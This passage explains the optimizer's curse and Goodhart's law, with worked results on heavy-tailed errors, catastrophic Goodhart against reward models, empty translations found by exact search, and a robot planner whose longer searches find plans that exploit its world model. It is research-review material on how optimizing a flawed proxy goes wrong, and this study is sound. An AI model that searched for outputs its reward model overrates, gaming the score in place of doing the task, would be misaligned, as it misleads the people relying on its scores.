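Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove versions of these results for agents that act over many steps. They also describe an exception to the idea that search error is mild. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule, and always accepts a small loss, can adopt a rule that does badly far in the future, because losses there count for little today. If each step is worth up to 1 point and the agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an expected loss of up to about 1.7 points, out of a possible 10, by the fiftieth step. If the agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge, the worst-case loss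 doesn't grow this way.

If a program can't rewrite itself, choosing an action with a near-maximal estimated score can do serious harm only if there is a large error in the estimates for the actions its search can reach. The estimate must be far too high for the chosen action or far too low for the best one. In the van example, the faulty map's score for the back lanes was 4.5 points too high, and its score for the motorway was correct. The loss could therefore be at most 4.5 points, and it was 4.0.

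The bound's weakness is that it depends on the largest error, e, while testers usually measure the average error. If a program's scores are off by 0.1 on average, but by 50 for one action in a million, then e is at least 50. Whether more searching helps such a program depends on how common its large errors are.

### When selection still raises true value

Overestimation by itself doesn't make a longer search harmful. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reliability is then one half, so the chosen candidate's true value is half its predicted score on average. As N grows, the average overestimate and the average true value increase by the same amount.

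The last column of the table adds a bug that gives one candidate in 1,000 an extra 100 points, whatever its true value.

| Candidates | Predicted score, no bug | True value, no bug | True value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

With ten candidates, the bug makes almost no difference. With 1,000, the program probably picks a candidate that has the bug, and that candidate's true value is usually ordinary. With a million, about 1,000 candidates have the bug and the program picks the highest-scoring of those, so the true value of its choice rises again. A second bug that added 10,000 points to one candidate in a million would end this rise early.

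A heavy-tailed error behaves like an endless series of such bugs, each rarer and larger than the one before. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) calculates how fast the maximum grows for Pareto distributions, one such family. With exponent 3 and a minimum of 1, the median of the largest draw is 2.5 among ten draws, 11 among 1,000 and 113 among a million. For a standard normal distribution, the maximum grows from 1.5 to 4.9 over the same range.

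To see why the tail matters, suppose a candidate is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its score is that value plus an independent error. If the score is 10, the error is 10 if the candidate is worth 0 and 9 if it is worth 1. The table gives the chance that the candidate is worth 1. The Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, is on the border between light and heavy tails.

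| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 94% | 60% | 51% |

A high score is strong evidence of a good candidate when the errors are normal, because an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than one of 9. If the errors follow a Pareto distribution, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so even a score of 100 is practically no evidence that the candidate is good.

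Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result of best-of-N depends on the distribution of the errors, when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. As N grows, the average true value of the selected candidate approaches the maximum if errors are normal and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average of an unselected candidate.

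Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give corresponding theorems for true values without an upper limit. They study how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If errors are independent and their tail falls faster than any exponential, this average rises without limit. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to that of all candidates, so extreme selection is no better than no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

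The second result depends on whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail. If the true values do, an extreme score usually means an extremely good candidate, as in a search for the rare start-up that makes a fortune.

Keeping the program close to its base distribution doesn't prevent catastrophic Goodhart either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if predicted scores are heavy-tailed, a program can raise the average score by any amount while keeping its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution arbitrarily close to zero. With the Pareto distribution above, moving 1% of the probability to scores over 1,000 raises the average by more than 10 points, at a divergence of about 0.15. Moving 0.001% to scores over a million raises the average by just as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003. The divergence is low because extreme scores aren't very rare in the base distribution.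 If scores were normally distributed, the first move would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

To test whether scores have heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's text. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate, with little success. A program that used the best find 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of 13.35, more than twice the limit for best-of-1,000. But they measured the scores, not the errors in them, and searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

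A search with few candidates may also fail to reveal that the errors have a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, drawing errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, true value rose and then fell, but with 30 it was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theorem implies that it must eventually come back down. They also show that a fault in the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates can change the average result by at most Nδ times the range of true values, so a test with few candidates can easily miss it.

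### Errors that depend on true value

The encouraging results for light tails assume that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. Such a violation would explain why other researchers had seen heavy selection make a language model's answers worse, even though the scores appear to have light tails.

They show in a footnote that even unbiased, light-tailed errors can put mediocre candidates at the top if the errors depend on the true values. In their example, true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A score above 6 requires either a true value above 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or a mediocre candidate with a large error. For a candidate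 worth 1, the error needs to exceed only 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6%. Nearly all the top scores therefore belong to mediocre candidates.

The footnote gives the limit of average true value as 0, but it is actually 1. As the threshold rises, candidates worth close to 1 make up more and more of those that reach it, because they need slightly smaller errors to do so. The argument still holds, because with independent errors of this kind average true value would rise without limit, while here it can't exceed 1.

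Gui and colleagues prove a related result that also explains Yudkowsky's ten actions. If errors are normally distributed and candidates with one particular true value have noisier estimates than all the others, the average true value of the chosen candidate approaches that value as N grows. When the noisiest candidates are bad, a large enough search therefore does worse than a random pick. This happened in some of their simulations. In one of these, the scores still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so the scorer could easily have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

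*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which selection drives true value to its minimum. True values are positive, and the lower a candidate's true value, the larger its error tends to be. The error has a Pareto distribution with exponent b and a minimum of 1. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, average true value is roughly 1/m^(b − 1). At a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5. A larger b means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail lowers average true value more in this case, which is the opposite of what happens when errors are independent of true value.

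Dependence between true values and errors isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the two are jointly normal and true values vary more than errors, true value keeps rising with the score, even when errors are correlated with true values. True value can fall as the score rises if errors vary more and tend to be high where true values are low. But then the scores are negatively correlated with true value across all candidates, which a modest test would reveal.

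### Which form of Goodhart's law this is

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Catastrophic Goodhart is an example of the weak version, despite its name, while Majka and El-Mhamdi's example is of the strong version.

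Yudkowsky called the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". A powerful search for high scores tends to find options whose scores exceed their true value, including options for which people defined the score badly, as Mickey did by omitting variables. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet stated the exact conditions for this. If scores and true values are jointly normal and positively correlated, for instance, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. The results on tails and dependence supply some of the conditions.

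Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways for a measure to fail:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: acting on the measure, or on something connected with it, breaks its link to the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind.
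- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and got cobra breeders.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A program that searches widely can also run into the extremal form when it reaches actions unlike those used to build or test its outcome model.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats it, but withdrew that claim in favor of a more modest one about calibration. Estimates are calibrated if consistently raising or lowering those of a given size wouldn't improve them. A program can learn to calibrate its estimates from past results. If actions it scored 9 have usually turned out to be worth 7, it can subtract 2 from later scores of 9. But it has few or no results for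 the extreme scores that a much larger search would find, so calibration doesn't address the extremal form.

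## A translation program that does worse when its search is complete

Researchers can rarely run a search to completion, so they can rarely say what it would have found. Machine translation is an exception. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the model's highest-scoring translation of every sentence in a standard test set and compared these translations with those from an ordinary, incomplete search. The incomplete search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, yet its translations were far better than the highest-scoring ones.

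### How the program scores and searches

A neural translation program writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the original sentence and the words so far. As Stahlberg (2019) explains in *Neural Machine Translation*, the program feeds each word it produces back into the network to get the next one, and stops when it produces a special end symbol. The score of a whole translation is the product of these probabilities:

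P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(end | x, y₁, …, yₙ)

Here x is the original sentence and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the translation.

A translation program only estimates how probable a text is, given the translations it learned from. Unlike the van's program, it doesn't predict what its choice would lead to. So the experiment can show what a complete search does with a flawed score, but it is not evidence about errors in predicting the results of actions.

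The usual way to look for a high-scoring translation is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations. With a beam of ten, it works like this:

1. Extend every partial translation by every word in the vocabulary, including the end symbol.
2. Keep the ten most probable results and discard the rest.
3. Repeat until the most probable translation on the list is complete.

With a beam of one, beam search becomes greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word. Beam search can miss the best translation if that translation's first few words look improbable.

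With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ translations of 20 words, far too many to check individually. Stahlberg and Byrne avoided checking them all by using the fact that a translation's probability can only fall as it grows, since each new word multiplies it by a number below 1. Suppose beam search has found a complete translation with a probability of 37 in a million. If a partial translation has already fallen to 30 in a million, no ending can bring it back above 37, so the program can discard it and all its continuations. The exact search follows the remaining branches one by one, and whenever it finds a better complete translation, it raises the threshold from 37 in a million to that translation's probability. When no branches are left, the best translation it has found is certain to be the highest-scoring one.

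### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and measured the quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU uses the proportions of the program's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also appear in a human translation. The score is the geometric mean of these four proportions, reduced if the output is shorter overall than the human translations. Output half as long loses 63% of its score.

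| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The highest-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three other translation programs, with different network designs or sizes, had empty top translations for 26% to 48% of sentences. BLEU is a rough measure because it gives a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the human one, but that hardly matters here, since an empty translation is useless by any measure.

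Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such programs need "just the right amount of beam search errors". The search errors also hide the model errors. A developer who uses a beam of ten sees a respectable BLEU score and no empty translations, so has no reason to suspect that the program often scores an empty translation highest. The van's program would look just as reliable if its search always stopped before it reached the back lanes.

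*Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much ordinary testing can miss. One English-to-German program scored 27.2 BLEU, and its top translation was empty for 64.7% of sentences. Another, whose training data also included machine translations of the training sentences, scored less than one point higher, at 28.1, but its top translation was empty for only 0.93%. A low rate of empty translations does not prove that a program's own scores are good, either. When Yan and colleagues extracted the ten highest-scoring translations of each sentence, standard programs ranked them by quality about as well as chance would.

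### Why zero words can beat twenty

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured the probabilities in a similar German-to-English program. On average, it gave each word of the human translation a probability of about 60%, so a 20-word translation has a probability of about 0.6²⁰, or 37 in a million. The probability of the empty translation has only one factor, the probability that the end symbol comes first, which was typically 82 in a million. At these averages, the empty translation is more probable than any human translation of 19 words or more.

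A small beam avoids the problem because an end symbol with a probability of 82 in a million is unlikely to be among the ten most probable first words. It is often among the 512 most probable, so a beam of 512 often includes it. The empty translation then stays on the list with its score unchanged, while the other translations become less probable with every word. At that beam size, the program returned an empty translation for 52.5% of Shi and colleagues' 200 test sentences.

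The training data contained no empty translations, so 82 in a million is an overestimate. Shi and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the program to give the correct word a probability of 90% instead of 100%. Without it, the average probability per word rose to 67%, which gives a 20-word translation a probability of over 300 in a million, compared with 131 in a million for the empty one. But 43% of the translations were still empty, because for longer sentences the empty translation remained the most probable.

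The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same symbol. A program that learns to make this symbol probable after ten, fifteen or thirty words also gives it some probability before the first word. When Shi and colleagues used a different end symbol for each sentence length, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. But the output was still only 74% as long as the human translations, so some bias toward short translations remained.

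Stahlberg and Byrne had found the same bias by restricting the exact search. They first required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as the original. Many of the translations that then scored highest were only 30% to 50% as long as the original, toward the short end of what the rule allowed.

They then fixed the length completely. Exact search took so long that they could use only 48.3% of the sentences. A beam of ten scored 37.0 on those sentences.

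| Search | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 |
| Exact, same length as the beam's translation | 37.0 |
| Exact, same length as the human translation | 37.9 |
| Beam of 10, score divided by length | 36.3 |
| Exact, score divided by length | 36.4 |

A complete search did no harm when all the candidates had the same length, so the damage came from comparing translations of different lengths. The last two rows use length normalization, which divides the log probability by the number of words so that length alone no longer counts against a translation. This also removed the harm from complete search, but left BLEU 0.6 points below the best ordinary result. Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a sign that the underlying fault remained. The evidence for a length bias is strong, but a gap of 0.6 points on fewer than half of the sentences is weak evidence that a fault remained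 after normalization.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example of the translations that rank below an empty one when the empty one is the most probable. The source sentence is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, and the table shows the most probable English translation at several lengths.

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability, per million |
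|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 367 |
| 4 | Four people died | 99 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 31 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 68 |

The 12-token translation is good, and the program gives it a higher probability than the vaguer 8-token translation. But it gives the empty translation more than five times the probability of the 12-token one.

### Whether the most probable text is the right target

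Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the decision to look for the single most probable translation rather than the program's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable outcome can be unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable record of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that record has a probability of only 0.003%, and a typical record contains about ten tails.

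To see what translation programs usually produce, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence according to the program's probabilities. Depending on the language pair, between 3% and 33% of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their draws, and those sentences had only about one each. The empty translation may be the most probable single output, but random draws almost never produce it.

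Eikema and Aziz tested a different rule, minimum Bayes risk. The program draws 30 translations, measures how similar each is to the others, and outputs the one with the highest average similarity. This average is an expected score like the one Yudkowsky's robot computes, with possible correct translations as the outcomes and similarity as the scoring function. Choosing the most probable translation is a special case of this rule in which an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so a translation with one word out of place scores the same as an empty one.

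The new rule did about as well as beam search overall, averaging 28.8 on the test sentences against beam search's 28.6 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. On average it did better for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, but it did worse for English to German (31.5 against 34.9). The results support the view that the probabilities contain useful information that the most probable translation doesn't capture. They don't show that the probabilities are accurate, and Shi and colleagues' work on the end symbol shows that at least one of them is inaccurate.

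Even with perfect probabilities, the highest-scoring text could be a bad one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper whose abstract could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways. Suppose one training example in a trillion is faulty, and the faulty examples are split equally among ten bad texts. Each bad text then has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A perfectly trained program must therefore give its highest score to a bad text, though random draws from its probabilities would produce one only once in a trillion times. The program's predictions are correct in this example, but using probability as the score is a mistake because a text's probability doesn't measure its quality.

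If this explanation is correct, a wider search should do less harm on tasks with few right answers. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by training the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. Translation quality peaked at a beam of four and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction improved up to a beam of about ten and then levelled off, and larger beams always found the highest-scoring correction. That correction had 40% of the total probability on average, which made it a much more reasonable target than the highest-scoring translation.

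### What a small beam adds

Eikema and Aziz's argument explains why a complete search does badly, but not why a small beam does so well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argue that it brings in a useful preference of its own. They measure each word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They prove that greedy search finds the exact maximum of

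log P(y | x) − λ × Σₜ (uₜ − min uₜ)²

as λ grows without limit. Here uₜ is the surprisal of the word at step t, and min uₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step. A similar result holds for larger beams. Beam search therefore acts like a penalty on very surprising steps, and Meister and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence.

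The empty translation is about as uneven as a text can be, because all its surprisal comes in one step. In Shi and colleagues' program, that step has a surprisal of 9.4, while the words of a human translation average 0.51 each. Meister and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, the sum of the squared surprisals, which is about 88.5 for the empty translation and 5.2 for a 20-word translation with evenly spread surprisal. With this penalty included, the 20-word translation scores better if the penalty's weight is more than about 0.01.

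The proof alone is weak support for the hypothesis, since one can describe many search methods as exact maximization of some chosen score. The experiments are more convincing. On English-to-French translation, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5 and 14.7 with a beam of 500. When Meister and colleagues added penalties for uneven surprisal, the beam of 500 scored about 36. But length normalization also kept the score above 35, so most of the gain could come from preventing overly short translations.

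### Probable answers from large language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran the exact search on language models with seven billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. This fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were trained to follow instructions. Some of the non-empty responses were also useless, such as a repetition of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions that have only one answer, which fits the results on grammar correction.

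Yoshida and colleagues lacked the computing resources to do this for the largest public models. More recent experiments move a model toward its more probable answers without finding the most probable one. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α, rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and sample from the new distribution. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows it approaches a search for the most probable answer. Using α = 4 on models with up to seven billion parameters, they nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and exceeded them on programming problems.

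Searching further can undo the gain from a limited search. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 8% to each of five correct answers, 10% to one wrong answer, and 0.1% to each of 500 other wrong answers.

| α | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 16 | 12% |

A small increase in α removes the many improbable mistakes, but a large one concentrates the probability on the most probable answer, which is wrong. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* that raising α from a given value helps only if, at that value, correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. They tested one model on 20 mathematics problems and found that accuracy on one problem was highest at α = 16, the largest value they tried, while on others it peaked at a middle value.

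The case for choosing more probable answers is weaker outside mathematics. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight ways of generating answers on six benchmarks, using models with up to eight billion parameters. Across different questions, answers with higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. But probability is useful for choosing among answers to one question only if it correlates with correctness among those answers. In samples of 32 answers to the same question, that correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. None of the methods that found more probable answers was consistently more accurate than ordinary sampling with a moderate tilt toward probable words.

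## A planner that searches inside a learned world model

A program that controls a robot usually has to predict what its actions will lead to, whereas a translation program scores a text without predicting its effects. Often nobody has written down the equations the robot's program needs, so it learns to predict from recordings. Researchers call the learned predictor a world model. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal. This closely matches Soares's description of an approximate maximizer, and training leaves unintended errors in the world model.

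Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a plan's actual results change as the search continues. On one navigation task, the planner's current plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the outcomes the model predicted for the plan kept improving.

### The model and the search

The models in these experiments work mainly from camera images. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. In the notation of Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, training adjusts the predictor f to make

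‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

as small as possible over many recorded steps. Here zₜ is the latent state at time t, aₜ is the action that followed, and zₜ₊₁ is the latent state of the next recorded image. The double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers.

To plan, the program encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then runs a sequence of H candidate actions through the predictor, using each predicted state as the input for the next step, and computes

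predicted cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

where ẑ is the predicted state after the last action. A low predicted cost is the same thing as a high predicted score.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a common way to look for a sequence with a low cost. The released settings that Tian and colleagues used work like this:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Predict where each sequence leads and compute its cost.
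3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread match those 30.
5. Go back to the first step, and after 30 rounds return the mean of the distribution as the plan.

Each plan in the main experiments has 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one latent state per block. A full search scores 9,000 action sequences.

CEM uses the best-rated sequences from each round to choose where to search next, so an error in the model can affect later rounds. Suppose the model badly overrates 10 of the first 300 sequences. They make up only 3% of the sample, but all ten could be among the 30 that CEM keeps. They would then contribute a third of the weight in the new mean, which is where the next round starts.

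The program can carry out the whole plan or only the beginning. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the second approach, in which the program takes the first step of the best-scoring plan, observes the world again, and makes a new plan. Replanning limits the harm from one bad plan, but it makes it harder to see how often a single search goes wrong.

### More rounds, worse plans

The largest fall was on Wall, a task in which an agent must get from one room to another through a door. The world model came from *DINO-WM* (2024). Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 Wall problems. After every round, they executed the current plan in the simulator from the starting position.

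They also computed a true cost, using the same formula as the predicted cost but with the image that the simulator actually reached. This separates errors in prediction from errors in scoring. The median predicted cost kept falling while the median true cost rose after round 11, so the fault lay mainly in the predictions. If the cost formula had been the problem, both costs could have fallen while the agent still failed.

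CEM often found a working plan and then discarded it, which the average success rate does not show. For 122 of the 148 problems (82%), it had a working plan in at least one of the 30 rounds, but its final plan worked for only 58 (39%). Stopping every search at the same round would not have saved most of the lost plans, since even the best round solved only 56% of the problems.

Success fell much less on two other tasks, which used a different world model, LeWM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it fell from a peak of 68% to 64% after 30 rounds. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, it fell from 80% to 77%. In all three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

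Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. They took the term from image recognition, where someone can adjust an image until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence, although to a person it looks like a mosaic of colored blocks. A planner's adversarial rate covers only the problems that it solved in at least one round, and is the share of those that its final plan fails to solve. For CEM on Wall, the rate is 64 out of 122, or 52%.

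They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a search method that averages all the candidates instead of keeping a fixed number, and gives much more weight to those with better scores. The PushT task is to push a T-shaped block into place, PointMaze is to move a ball through a maze, and Reacher is to touch a target with a two-jointed arm.

| Task | Search method | World model | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Adversarial rate |
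|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
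| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM with CEM appears in both groups. It lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze, so a good record on one task is weak evidence about another.

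### Mislabeled positions

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. Each recorded step included an image and a stored position. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out recordings looked normal because those recordings contained the same mistake.

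As a result, the model predicted only half of the real change in position. If the goal is 20 units away, actions that add up to 20 would reach it according to the stored positions, but they would carry the agent 40 units in the simulator. The failing plans did use actions that were too large.

Retraining the model briefly on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. When the researchers read the corrected positions off the images instead of taking them from the simulator, the success rate was 85% and the adversarial rate was 3%. On 50 of the problems, the success rate was 84% after retraining with the corrected labels and 42% after the same retraining with the original ones, so the extra training alone didn't explain the gain.

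Even with a perfect model, the adversarial rate would be positive if plans wobbled around the edge of the goal, because any of 30 rounds can count as a success but only the last can count as a loss. On Wall, this wobble can explain very little of the 52%, since the rate was only 5% with correct labels. The 47% on Reacher is harder to interpret because there is no similar comparison with a corrected model.

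The Wall result is thus partly due to a bug in one dataset, which developers can fix once they know about it. But the ordinary test for a world model, prediction error on held-out recordings, didn't reveal this bug. The search revealed it by choosing actions for which the error mattered.

### Why the failing plans looked good

One safeguard is to have the program detect a bad plan before using it. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this purpose on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. That chance is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

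| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Size of the largest action | 61% | 50% |
| Share of actions outside the range in the training data | 63% | 56% |

The predicted cost doesn't distinguish good final plans from bad ones because the search has already minimized it, so both have low values. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where the researchers could compare an earlier working plan with a later failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. Novelty scores fail for a similar reason. The search looks for a predicted ending that resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. The predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the failing plans on Wall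 and 95% of those on Cube.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data also had a limited effect. On Wall, it raised success from 39% to 52% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside the range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The model mispredicted the outcome of combining actions in those failing plans, even though each action was within the range.

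On TwoRoom, the same limit lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but also lowered success from 77% to 70%. With the limit, CEM found a working plan in at least one round for only about 141 of the 200 problems, down from 165. A planner that never finds a working plan cannot lose one, so a low adversarial rate is not enough to show that a planner is good.

To see how model error comes to dominate the search, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. This percentage plays the same role as reliability in Smith and Winkler's correction for noisy estimates. It probably falls because CEM's candidates become more alike, so the real differences between them shrink faster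 than the errors.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' own remedy uses a fact about plans that has no counterpart for images: a plan contains the actions that are supposed to cause the predicted states. They trained a small network on real recordings to take two consecutive latent states and output the action between them. During the search, this network reads the actions back from the predicted states of each candidate. The planner then adds a penalty for any mismatch:

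new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the planned actions and the ones read back, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model gives a working plan a cost of 5 and a failing plan a cost of 3. The planner will prefer the working plan if the penalty for the failing one is more than 2 points higher. The check doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to push the ranking far enough in the right direction.

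The models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same place. Going left and then right, for example, may end in the same place as going right and then left. A network therefore can't recover the separate actions from the states before and after, though on tasks like these it can recover their sum. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sum explained 96% of its variation on held-out data, while a network that predicted each action did no better than guessing the average. Penalizing a plan because its actions don't match those predicted from the states penalizes good plans as well as bad ones.

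The table compares the remedies when the program searches once and executes the plan without replanning. The ensemble has five predictors, and the planner adds a penalty when they disagree.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM, 60 rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| CEM with 900 candidates per round | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| CEM with actions limited to the familiar range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
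| CEM stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM with an ensemble | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| CEM with each action read back | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| CEM with the sum read back | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| CEM with the sum read back, 60 rounds | 65% | 82% | 80% |

Reading back the sum works best on all three tasks and increases planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. The figures for early stopping overstate its benefit because the researchers picked the best round after seeing the results. When they chose the round in advance, using separate problems, early stopping gave no gain on TwoRoom.

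The last row shows that doubling the number of rounds on Wall lowered success from 76% to 65%, even with the penalty in place. The search now minimizes a combination of two networks' outputs, so it can favor plans for which both networks are wrong.

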